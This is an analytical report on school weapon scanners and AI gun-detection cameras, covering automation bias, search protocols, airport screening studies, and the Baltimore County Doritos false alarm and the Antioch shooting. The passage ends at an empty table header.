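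A teacher watching students arrive is rightly confident that nearly all of them are unarmed, and each scan without an alarm matches her expectation. Because so few students carry weapons, a detector that missed every weapon would match her expectation almost exactly as often as a perfect one. The only frequent mismatches are false alarms. If she judges the scanner by how often it matches her expectation, lowering its sensitivity will make it seem better, even though it will miss more weapons.

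She would hear of too few misses to correct her mistake. An average Baltimore school has 519 entries a morning. If one student in 5,000 is again assumed to be armed, a detector with a 90 percent hit rate would miss a weapon about once every 96 school days, compared with about once every 19 days for one with a 50 percent hit rate. If one miss in ten comes to light, which is only a guess, staff would hear of a miss about every five years with the better detector and about once a year with the worse one. Even with the worse detector, staff would have roughly a 40 percent chance of hearing of no misses in a given 180-day year.

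When staff do learn of a miss, they may overcorrect. Utica's high school began to replace its scanners within weeks of the stabbing. It had good reasons to distrust the seller's claims by then, but a single miss is very weak evidence about the hit rate. Yin and colleagues found that people gave substantial weight to a model's results on just 20 cases, and warn that a small sample may poorly reflect how well a model usually works.

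The experiments on feedback therefore apply well to alarms but poorly to silent scans. Staff open the bags that trigger alarms, so they will soon learn if a scanner produces more false alarms than claimed, but they may never learn if it misses more weapons than claimed. After a few months, a searcher may trust alarms too little while still trusting silent scans as much as they did when they first heard the sales claims.

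The experiments can't show how large this effect is at a school. Most participants faced no consequences for a mistake, while a searcher may worry about being the person who let a gun in. Few tasks involved handling a physical object or confronting a teenager. There is also little research on trained screeners. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that only a few studies have examined automated aids even in baggage screening, where the technology has a much longer history than in schools.

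### Which remedies work

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes seems to help less than hoped. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that in chest radiography, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A staff handbook's statement that no detector is perfect is unlikely to work better.

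Explaining the accuracy figure more clearly may not be enough either. Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and colleagues used familiar analogies to explain how accurately an AI system predicted loan outcomes. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little. The researchers think this may have been because people overestimated their own ability.

To correct that kind of misjudgement, Yin and colleagues suggest having people make their own predictions before using a model, so they can see how good they are at the task. Their experiments did not test whether this improves trust calibration, since every participant judged first. Judging first also doesn't stop people from deferring to the machine afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms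 after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, greater trust in the AI was the main reason.

Staff at a walk-through scanner can't usefully judge a closed bag before seeing the scanner's result, because they can't see inside the bag. Judging first would suit an X-ray machine whose operator looks at the image before the software marks it, but it wouldn't work with a machine that shows staff only red or green.

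Better evidence supports letting people experience failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, exposed some volunteers to an aid's rare failures while they learned to run a simulated process-control system. These volunteers later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not eliminate the problem.

Airports do something similar throughout a screener's career, using software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that real threats are too rare to give screeners this kind of feedback. However, the feedback is mainly about the screener's own performance. A screener who is told she missed a projected knife does not learn whether an automated detector would have caught a real one.

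A school would need to give feedback on both kinds of failure. If a tester's item sets off the scanner and the searcher fails to find it, the searcher needs to know. If the item sets off no alarm, everyone at the door needs to know, including staff who did nothing wrong. In the chemical-plant experiment, volunteers who expected individual feedback cross-checked more than those who only had a partner, so telling each person how they did should also help when two people share a task. Staff who hear only that "the checkpoint failed" can't tell whether to search more carefully after an alarm or rely less on the absence of one.

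## People and bags that the detector clears

Under an alarm-only protocol, most people get no second look. Even at Baltimore's alarm rate of 30 percent, about 363 of the 519 students who enter an average high school each morning go straight to class. If one of them has a weapon, the scanner records the same clear result for that student as for the others.

### How a miss comes to light

Staff usually learn of a miss from an incident, a tip or a test. In Utica, a stabbing exposed one miss and tips led staff to three more knives. At Antioch High School in Nashville, a fatal shooting in 2025 revealed that the camera software had missed a gun.

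Without such an event, even years of searching may reveal nothing. In January 2022, Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools, in North Carolina, asked a school district in Spartanburg, South Carolina, about the Evolv scanners it had used since 2019. Spartanburg was searching about a quarter of its students by hand and had never found a weapon with the scanners, according to Vice's *‘The Least Safe Day’* (2022), which draws on almost 2,000 emails from Charlotte-Mecklenburg. The Spartanburg officer who answered thought the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons.

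He may have been right. But perhaps no student would have brought a weapon anyway, or some did and the scanners missed the weapons. The searches could not show which explanation was correct, because staff searched only students who had set off an alarm. Spartanburg learned that its scanners could miss a handgun only by testing them with one.

### Thirty guns and one in Charlotte-Mecklenburg

Charlotte-Mecklenburg bought the scanners for its 21 high schools and began installing them in March 2022. Vice reports that during the 2021–22 school year, people found 30 guns on the district's campuses by other means, and the scanners found one, a loaded handgun at Berry Academy of Technology.

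The scanners could not have missed 30 of the 31 guns, because staff and police found 23 of them in the first four months of the school year, before the district owned a scanner. They found seven more between January and June, and for part of that time no school had a scanner. The district has about 180 campuses, so some of the seven may have turned up at schools that never had one. Schools with scanners didn't necessarily have one at every door. When Ardrey Kell High School began scanning in May, it scanned at only one entrance.

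At least one of the later guns never went through a scanner. An administrator at Harding High School found it in a book bag that the student had kept away from the checkpoint. The district's communications staff wanted to cite this case as evidence that the scanners work. The scanner may have changed the student's behaviour, but IPVM researcher Donald Maye told Vice that the outcome would have been the same with the machine unplugged.

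The figures are therefore compatible with almost any hit rate. If none of the seven guns passed through a scanner, the one gun the scanners detected may have been the only one that did. If all seven did, the scanners detected one gun in eight, and any guns that nobody found would lower the rate further.

Another case shows that a miss can be hard to confirm even with a photograph. A student at Julius L. Chambers High School posted a picture of himself holding a gun in a school restroom. The district said publicly that there was no evidence of a gun getting past a detector, because nobody knew when he had taken the picture. In an email to communications staff, the district's police chief used the student's account to date the picture to about two weeks before he posted it in May 2022. The school had installed its scanners by then, so if the date is right, the gun was in the school while they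 were in use, but that doesn't establish which door it came through.

The district also pointed to the fall from 23 guns to seven as a sign of success. Vice found that the decline had begun months before the scanners arrived and suggested that other measures, such as an anonymous tip system on a smartphone app, did more. The timing makes it unlikely that the scanners caused most of the fall, though it doesn't prove that the app did.

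### Who looks at a bag when there is no alarm

At many airport checkpoints, a screener looks at the X-ray image of every cabin bag, including bags the software has cleared. The software draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. For checked baggage at large US airports, an officer sees the image only if the machine has raised an alarm. One reason for the difference is that passengers can't reach a knife in the hold, so a machine that looks only for explosives covers most of the danger there. In the cabin, somebody also has to look for guns and knives.

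Airports that have screeners view every image must also decide whether a screener may overrule the machine. Under *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener studies the framed area and can clear the bag. Under *automated decision*, every bag that triggers an alarm is searched.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports, comparing these two methods with screening without software support. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable in practice. Experienced screeners recognised complete bombs well without help, while those with less than a year in the job benefited substantially from the software. Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, adds that detection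 of explosives without a triggering device improved only when screeners could not overrule the alarm.

That experiment concerned bags with an alarm. The best evidence on the value of viewing the other bags comes from the team that had earlier found screeners ignoring true alarms. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) analysed the results of 98 professional screeners in a simulated task. The software marked 75 percent of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9 percent of the other images. One group saw bombs that were fairly easy to recognise, and another saw harder ones.

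Screeners acted on 58 percent of the true alarms in the easier images and 46 percent in the harder ones. They also looked at every image without an alarm, but found only 40 percent of the unmarked bombs in the easier images and 18 percent in the harder ones. These rates allow a rough comparison of four ways to run a checkpoint, assuming that screeners would behave the same way under each.

| Who looks, and who decides | Bombs sent to a bag search, easier images | Bombs sent to a bag search, harder images |
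|---|---|---|
| Screener sees only images with an alarm and may clear them | 44% | 35% |
| Screener sees every image and may clear alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Every bag with an alarm goes to a search, and nobody views the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Every bag with an alarm goes to a search, and a screener views the rest | 85% | 80% |

In this experiment, the harm from letting screeners dismiss alarms outweighed the benefit of having them view the cleared images. Of the two middle rows, the one in which screeners see no images would therefore stop more bombs. An airport can avoid the harm and keep the benefit by searching every bag that raises an alarm and having a screener view the rest. Without that screener, nobody would look for guns or knives in the cleared bags, because the software looked only for explosives.

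Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed bombs to over-reliance on the software, but that is probably only part of the explanation. On the easier images, screeners with the software found only about half the bombs, and another group with no software to rely on found even fewer. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, so the percentages depend heavily on those particular images.

Viewing every image can improve detection much more when threats are easier to recognise. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave 112 screeners a similar task with software that again marked 75 percent of the bombs. The screeners found more than 90 percent of the bombs, according to *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre that supplied the images. They must therefore have recognised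 at least 60 percent of the bombs that the software had not marked. Viewing every image thus added at least 15 percentage points of detection, compared with fewer than five for the harder images in the 2022 experiment.

The 2025 experiment also showed that screeners missed more knives when the software framed a harmless area in a bag that contained a knife elsewhere. Detection of guns was less affected, probably because guns are larger and more alike in shape. CASRA recommends instructing screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The same instruction makes sense for a school searcher whose tablet shows a box around one pocket.

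CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reported that most countries using explosives detection for cabin bags sent bags that set off an alarm straight to a search. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues wrote that some countries still let screeners resolve alarms on screen, because high false alarm rates can slow a checkpoint. CASRA wants screeners to keep checking images for bombs under either method, since the machines miss some that only a person can find. The centre sells training for X-ray screeners, so it has an interest in keeping them at work. But its researchers also recommend taking decisions about alarms away from screeners, which makes the advice more credible.

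Newer software also marks guns and knives, which weakens one reason for having a viewer. CASRA (2025) has run an eye-tracking experiment on whether screeners look less carefully when they have this software, and whether they perform worse when it misses a threat. CASRA had not finished analysing the data as of June 2025.

Some schools already screen bags without anyone watching the scanner images, because the belt on Evolv's eXpedite bag scanner stops only when the software detects a potential threat. At Byrnes High School, the scanner passed about 331,000 bags without flagging them for anyone to check.

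A school could put a person at the screen. At five seconds each, 519 bags would take one viewer 43 minutes, which just fits a 45-minute arrival period. At the 15 seconds that many airports allow, the school would need three viewers. Sterchi found that screeners working in a quiet room away from the checkpoint could view images for an hour without getting worse, though they reported more distress than colleagues who took breaks. Those screeners were trained, and a teacher who has never learned to read X-ray images would probably find far fewer of the weapons that the software missed.

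### What random checks add

Walk-through scanners don't produce an image of a bag's contents, so staff can check a cleared student only by searching. If a detector alarms on 60 percent of weapons and a search finds 90 percent of the weapons present, searches after alarms stop 54 percent of all weapons (0.6 × 0.9). If staff also search a random 5 percent of the people the detector clears, they stop another 1.8 percent (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.9), for a total of 55.8 percent.

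This is a small gain for the extra work. At an average Baltimore school with a 5 percent alarm rate, the random checks would raise the number of searches from 26 a morning to about 51. Staff could get the same 1.8 points by searching more carefully after alarms and finding 93 percent of the weapons in those searches instead of 90. If the random checks leave staff so rushed that they find less than 87 percent in those searches, the school will stop fewer weapons than before.

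An alarm is weaker evidence that a student is armed at a school with many false alarms. At a 5 percent alarm rate, a student who sets off this detector is about 28 times as likely to be armed as one it clears. If the same detector raised alarms on 30 percent of students, the ratio would fall to 3.5. If it raised alarms on almost everyone, searching the students it flagged would be not much better than searching at random. A school with many false alarms therefore gives up less by searching at random, but it also has the least time for extra searches.

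Random checks are more likely to catch someone who carries a weapon regularly than someone who brings one once. A detector that misses an object on Monday may well miss it again on Tuesday, because neither the object nor the software has changed, but the random selection is made anew each day. If a school searches a random 5 percent of students each day and a search finds 90 percent of weapons, a student whose weapon never sets off the scanner has a 4.5 percent chance of being caught if they bring it once, and about a 60 percent chance if they bring it every day for 20 school days.

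The checks may also deter students who know about them, but this would be as hard to prove as the deterrent effect that Spartanburg's officer credited to the scanners.

Random checks also keep searchers familiar with the routine. At a school with few alarms, a searcher may otherwise go whole mornings without opening a bag. But nearly every randomly checked bag will be harmless, so the checks give little practice at finding anything. Airports deal with this by adding threats through projected images and covert tests, which raise the share of cabin-bag images containing a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent, according to CASRA. A school would have to plant test items to get a similar effect.

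### Why random checks measure misses poorly

The hit rate is hard to estimate from random checks, the only routine searches that can find a weapon the detector has cleared, because such weapons are extremely rare. Suppose one student in 5,000 is armed. With the 60 percent detector and a 5 percent alarm rate, the average Baltimore school would make about 4,400 random checks in a 180-day year and could expect them to find one weapon every three years.

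A year of random checks without finding a weapon would be weak evidence that the scanner works, because that result is likely with either detector. The chance is 71 percent with the 60 percent detector and 92 percent with the 90 percent detector.

A large district can combine results from its schools. Across Baltimore's 27 high schools, the same checks would find about nine weapons a year, but chance alone could easily make that number four or 17. After nearly 120,000 searches, the district could therefore estimate only that the hit rate was between about 44 and 77 percent. An authorised tester who carried a test item through the detector 100 times could estimate the hit rate for that item to within about ten percentage points either way, and could finish in days.

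A single gun found in a random check is still worth investigating, and staff can ask the manufacturer why the scanner cleared it. But one find isn't enough to estimate how often the scanner misses guns.

### The case for stopping only people with alarms

Searching everybody is the surest way to find what the detector misses, but the staffing it requires is a strong argument against it. At one minute a search, an average Baltimore school would need about 12 searchers to get 519 students through in 45 minutes, compared with 3.5 if staff search only the 30 percent who set off an alarm. Charlotte-Mecklenburg had trouble even when staff searched only those who set off an alarm. On Ardrey Kell's first day of scanning, ten people worked at one entrance, and the principal wrote that the school did not have the manpower.

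Searching more people also makes the queue longer, and the people waiting in it are exposed to attack. Riedman, of the K-12 School Shooting Database, told IPVM that entry checkpoints can leave hundreds of students lined up every morning. He pointed to shootings in Kentucky and Texas in which the victims were at the entrance before school began. Riedman argues from this against having detectors at all, but it is also a reason to keep lines short at schools that have them. An alarm-only protocol keeps the line shorter than any other form of search.

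The detector also spares most students a daily search. If staff searched everyone, a student who attends for 180 days would be searched 180 times a year. At a 5 percent alarm rate, the average student is searched nine times, and randomly searching 5 percent of the students the detector clears would raise that to between 17 and 18. Almost all students have nothing to hide, and some would find it humiliating to have an adult go through their belongings in front of classmates.

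Staff who search cleared students also can't spend that time on anything else. Riedman told IPVM that 70 percent of the shootings in his database happened outside the school building, where no search at the door would have prevented them. He would rather schools gave parents free gun locks and taught people to recognise a student in crisis. Even a district that disagrees with him about detectors could decide that 25 more searches a morning are a poor use of its staff.

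These arguments are much stronger against searching everyone than against a small random check. They also depend on the detector's hit rate. Searching only after an alarm gives up very little safety if the detector catches 95 percent of weapons, but if it catches 60 percent, four weapons in ten get through without a search. A school that doesn't know its hit rate can't tell how much safety it gives up.

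### Who gets picked

If a school searches some of the students its detector clears, it needs a way to choose them. Leaving the choice to staff is simple, but they may pick students who look dangerous to them, which can mean picking by race, clothes or reputation. Such bias would also be hard to detect, because the school's overall search rate would still be 5 percent. If all 25 daily searches fell on a group that made up a fifth of the students, each member would face about 45 extra searches a year and everyone else would face none.

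The weapons found could then appear to justify the choice. Suppose two groups of equal size carry weapons equally often, and staff search one of them three times as often as the other. About three-quarters of the weapons they find will come from that group, only because staff search it more. Students outside the group would also have much less reason to expect a search, so the checks would deter them less.

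True random selection avoids this by giving every cleared student the same chance of being searched. A device can pick the student, and staff should not be able to skip that student or substitute another. Staff can still search a particular student based on real information, such as a tip that the student has a knife, and *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* ordinarily requires reasonable grounds of this kind. A school should record such searches separately, so that staff can't pass off a search based on a hunch as random.

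Random selection will feel unfair to some people. In a school of 519 students with a 5 percent check, chance alone would result in about one random search a year for the least-searched student and about 18 for the most-searched. The parents of the most-searched student will probably suspect that someone is singling out their child, and the school will need a record of the draws to show them that the selection was random.

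## Human review of camera gun alarms

With a camera system, people check only after an alarm, and they work from pictures. If they confirm a false alarm, the first person to see the actual object may be a police officer with a gun drawn.

This happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. The inquiry and lawsuit that followed make the county's camera system one of the best documented.

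### From the software to the police

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert's software in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. It analyses video from between 7,000 and 9,600 cameras (sources differ on the number). According to the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), detections above a set threshold go to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who decide which to send on to the district.

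Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains the district's part. Trained staff in its safety office review the alarm, then either validate it and notify the county police or cancel it. After a cancellation, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and some other staff receive the same notices "for awareness purposes".

| Who looks | What they see | Time taken at Kenwood High School | What they can stop |
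|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewer | A still image, a close-up, a short clip and a map | Seconds | The whole alarm, before the district hears of it |
| District safety office | The forwarded images and video | Up to two minutes | The call to the police |
| Principal | The same notice, on a phone | No set time | Nothing, officially |
| Police officers at the scene | The student and the object | Arrived six minutes after the principal's call | The detention and search |

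The checks are supposed to happen in order. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, then-superintendent Myriam Rogers said emergency personnel get the information once someone has verified a credible threat. But 10 of the 15 people who received the Kenwood alarm worked for the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The students say in their legal complaint that the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alarm. If so, the police had the picture while the safety office was still deciding whether the police needed it.

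Omnilert's 2023 *AI gun detection Baltimore schools* advertises that the product can, within seconds, verify a detection and start automated responses such as locking doors and notifying police. This speed would be valuable in a real attack, but it leaves the district's staff little time to catch a mistake by the company's reviewer.

### How many alarms needed the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, Matthews reports. Of the alarms that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required anyone to notify the police. Together, the two figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's detections needed a police response.

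The Banner says staff received "thousands" of alarms in that time. If there were 2,000, the safety office had about three a day to review, and fewer than 20 in two years needed the police. The software would have flagged about 50,000 objects to produce those 2,000 alarms, so without the company's reviewers, the district would have had to check nearly 70 objects a day.

The district pays $560,000 a year for this monitoring, and the whole contract is worth $2.6 million over three years. If the contract includes the monitoring fee, human review accounts for about two-thirds of the AI system's price.

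The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99 percent of the alarms were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes a similar figure to the inspector general. The inspector general's findings show only that fewer than 1 percent of the alarms required police. Some of the others were still justified because they involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

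The word "false" has the same problem when applied to the detections that Omnilert's staff dismissed. Omnilert's *Experts share the value of AI security technology* draws on a radio interview with the inspector general, Richard Henry, and lists detections of police officers, school resource officers (police officers assigned to schools), stage props and games of Senior Assassin, which students usually play with water guns. An officer's pistol is a real gun, so the software identified the object correctly, but there was no threat.

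This distinction matters little to a principal who receives an alarm, because on either reading at least 99 in every 100 alarms don't require police. It does matter for judging how well the software recognises guns, which would require a count of what the objects turned out to be.

Omnilert also quotes Henry as saying that the system "works 100% of the time". This may fairly describe how reliably the software sends its detections to a person, but it can't be a hit rate, because reviewing alarms can't reveal guns that didn't trigger one. Similarly, the 96 percent figure doesn't show whether the company's reviewers ever dismissed a real threat.

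### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent the district an alarm with his picture.

The software had put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, according to the complaint. Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. The word "verified" may have misled people. The company seems to use it to mean that a reviewer thought the image needed the district's attention, but a principal could easily think somebody had confirmed a gun.

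Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager, and a police sergeant who works with the schools reviewed the alarm and cancelled it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which describes the complaint in detail, they recognised a bag of chips. The system then automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alarm.

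After police showed Allen the image, he told The Baltimore Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. It declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how excusable the company reviewer's mistake was. But three people who had a minute or two corrected the mistake, which suggests that a few seconds may be too short to review a doubtful image.

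A reviewer at Omnilert could reasonably forward a doubtful image to the district, because dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, while a needless review takes the district a couple of minutes. In the Kenwood case, the reviewer may also have looked less carefully because someone else would check, as volunteers did in the experiments on redundant checkers, though there is no evidence of this. Forwarding doubtful images is safe only if nobody acts on them before the district has decided.

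At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, Kenwood's principal reported the alarm to the school resource officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The complaint says officers were on their way by 7:21, and the first arrived at 7:23. The safety office never called the police. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, points out that the principal had contacted the officer independently.

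The principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The district's timeline says the first officer came in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". If both accounts are right, the principal's doubt was lost between the message and the dispatch.

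In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, the students' lawyer, Len Kamdang, says the officers all had the image, a photo of one of the boys holding the bag. He blames people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". His criticism seems right about the last few minutes but not the whole evening, because three people had judged the image correctly before 7:07.

None of the four students had a gun. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen says about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. The complaint says officers handcuffed and searched all four students. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says police detained all four but searched one, and the principal's letter to families also mentions the search of only one person.

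According to the same CBS story, the alarm was cancelled after the police search. But the district's timeline shows that staff cancelled it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general opened an inquiry after several complaints and reported in November 2025. The Banner quotes the report as saying the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". The software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed to the false alarm.

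The report's most useful finding is that zooming in on the alarm video on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal received the alarm as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The principal told investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had cleared the grounds, before noticing the cancellation.

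The district had expected administrators to take their concerns to its security office, and this administrator apparently tried to contact safety staff. It isn't clear whether the attempt came before or after the message to the resource officer. If it came before, the safety office had made the right decision, but the administrator, who needed to know about it, couldn't reach the office.

The district told investigators it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on, but they couldn't confirm this because it produced no attendance logs. The report found that there had been only a few meetings about the system and no individual training. UA.News goes further and says the principal had received no Omnilert training at all.

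The report made recommendations on three parts of the process:

- The safety office should review how many people receive alarms.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alarm in the same format.
- Executive staff and county police should train on the notification rules twice a year.

The district said it would adopt them. It had announced retraining about a week after the incident, and said all administrators and its police partners had completed it in November.

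Some complaints had accused the software of targeting students of color. The inspector general found no bias, which the Banner attributes to the software being designed to consider objects, not a person's race or gender. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of error rates, because a system that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if its cameras show dark skin less clearly. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined by analyzing the software.

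Omnilert and the district both said the system had worked as intended. The software did flag something and people did review it, but this doesn't show that the system was well designed. Omnilert told CBS News that its involvement ended once the alarm was marked as resolved, yet its notification system included the text messages that could hide a cancellation.

Within weeks of the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alarm brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. Officers moved students, searched the school and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025), which relies on a local television report. Either the safety office validated this alarm, in which case both human reviews failed, or the police again responded without its approval.

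### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three other students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, the school board, the principal, several police officers and the executive director of school safety, one of the three people who had cancelled the alarm. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has ruled on these claims.

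According to the complaint, the principal opened the original alarm more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The inspector general's account is similar but explains how someone could honestly have missed the cancellation. The complaint also alleges that the principal and the resource officer later joked about the incident in texts. One policeman allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

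Besides damages, the students want a court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. According to UA.News, the company expressed sympathy for the students and said that its system sends anything that could be a weapon for review, and that an alarm should lead to no further action once a person has cancelled it. Both sides agree that police shouldn't respond to a cancelled alarm, but they disagree about who should have prevented the response.

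### A clarinet in Florida

At Kenwood, the district's review worked, but its decision got lost. In another case, human review itself apparently failed. A Florida middle school went into lockdown in December 2025 because ZeroEyes' software had mistaken a student's clarinet for a gun. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* attributes the mistake to the software, but if ZeroEyes' analysts review every detection, as the company says, one of them must have approved the image too.

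Nobody had cancelled the alarm, so better delivery of cancellations would not have helped. A second review might have helped, but ZeroEyes' analysts call 911 themselves, so a school has little chance to correct them before it has to act. With a real gun, calling 911 directly would save the minute or two that Baltimore County spends on its own review.

A lockdown is frightening, but it is less dangerous than officers pointing guns at a student. Schools can reasonably accept weaker evidence for locking doors than for sending armed police to a particular person. Applying different standards is difficult when the same confirmation triggers both responses.

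### Antioch High School

Human review can't begin until the software has flagged something. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The district had approved a $1 million contract in 2023 for Omnilert's software and its installation, but the system raised no alarm before the shooting. (Some web pages wrongly say that the school was using Evolv scanners.)

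Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the positions of the shooter and the gun meant "the weapon was not visible" to the cameras. He denied that the software had failed to recognise it. A district spokesperson similarly said that the system works, but not "in every instance, in every spot". Both had an interest in this account, since Omnilert had sold the system and the district had bought it. The account is still plausible, because a student can keep a gun hidden until he fires.

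The difference affects how a school should judge the technology. Let v be the chance that a gun comes into a camera's view in time, r the chance that the software then recognises it, and c and d the chances that the company and the district each pass a real alarm. The share of guns that lead to a police call through the system is

v × r × c × d

As an invented example, suppose half of guns come into view, the software recognises 90 percent of those, and each of two human reviews passes 95 percent of real alarms. The system would then lead to a police call for about 41 percent of guns. Perfect software would raise this to only 45 percent, while bringing 80 percent of guns into view would raise it to 65 percent. Whatever the real numbers are, the share of guns that come into view limits the share that can lead to a police call. If Fraser is right that the Antioch gun never came into view, neither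 better software nor better reviewers would have helped.

Antonyous Henin, a student grazed in the arm by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* quotes his complaint as alleging that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility could cause the system to miss a gun. According to Matthews, the suit says the company did not adequately disclose these limits.

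The complaint contrasts them with Omnilert's advertising, Futurism reports. The company allegedly promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". It also allegedly suggested that visual gun detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 massacre at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. No court has ruled on these allegations either.

Fraser's explanation may help the software's reputation more than it helps the company's defense in this lawsuit. If a gun has to be in a camera's view, the software can detect it "before a shot is fired" only when the shooter shows it early enough. The legal question is likely to be how clearly Omnilert told its customers about this limit. As with Evolv's claims, a buyer who believed the advertising could have dropped other checks that might catch a hidden gun.

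The complaint says Omnilert changed its website after the shooting to mention false alarms and the role of human review in reducing them. Its argument that this confirms the company already knew of the system's limits is less convincing. The changes concern false alarms, but the alleged failure at Antioch was that the system raised no alarm for a gun. Companies also sometimes add warnings because of what they have just learned.

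One of Henin's lawyers, Chris Smith, asked why the system was any better than a metal detector. It is clearly worse at finding a gun under a jacket, but it may be better when someone is carrying a gun openly across a car park, because a detector at the door can't raise an alarm until the person reaches it. Baltimore County uses both Omnilert and OPENGATE walk-through detectors. David Riedman, of the K-12 School Shooting Database, would rather districts spent the money on counsellors, since he has "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification". His objection is strongest where cameras would raise the alarm only after the shooting had started, when people in the building would already be calling for help.

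### Who should be able to call the police

After Kenwood, the district concentrated on retraining. Training probably helps, but a rough calculation shows that it isn't enough. If the district received 2,000 alarms in two years and each went to 15 people, there were 30,000 chances for someone to mistake a cancelled alarm for a live one. Even at a rate of one mistake per 30,000 chances, the district should expect about one in two years. Few training courses could make people more reliable than that, so the district also needs to reduce the number of chances.

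One person on duty should have the authority to decide whether a camera alarm goes to the police, with a named deputy in case that person is unavailable. Three people agreed to cancel the alarm at Kenwood, but a worried principal needs one number that somebody will answer. The district now tells administrators to contact either the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The executive director of schools wasn't among the three who cancelled the Kenwood alarm, so a principal could still reach someone who doesn't know the alarm was cancelled.

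A cancellation should also change the alarm itself. At Kenwood, the cancellation came as a separate text, and recipients could still open, enlarge and forward the original picture. If "cancelled" were written across the image and video, a principal could hardly miss it, even after zooming in. Omnilert's app could help by showing everyone the same current version, but only if recipients stop using the old texts. A screenshot taken before the cancellation would still look like an active alarm, so anyone who receives one should check whether the alarm has been cancelled before acting.

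The hardest change would be to send the police only alarms that the safety office has validated. Ten police employees received the Kenwood alarm directly, and the inspector general warned that the district loses control over notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR. In a real attack, waiting for validation might delay the police by up to two minutes, about as long as officers took to reach Kenwood after the dispatch. A district that considers this too long could have officers start driving during the review, as long as the dispatcher confirms the alarm with the safety office before they approach anyone.

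This restriction should apply only to images from the cameras. A teacher who sees a student with a gun should call 911 immediately, and a principal who receives an unreviewed alarm should be free to lock the doors. But if the only evidence is a picture the safety office has already seen, the principal should call that office, and a resource officer who receives the picture should do the same before calling the precinct.

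## What was tested before human checks were cut in four other fields

School districts have mostly bought detectors before finding out how much searching they would still need to do. Governments and hospitals have also had to choose whether to test first, with machines used by soldiers at roadblocks, customs officers, airport screeners and radiologists. Some tested the machines before reducing human checks, while others learned how well the machines worked only after people had begun to rely on them.

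| Machine | Claim | Human check at stake | Test, and who ran it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
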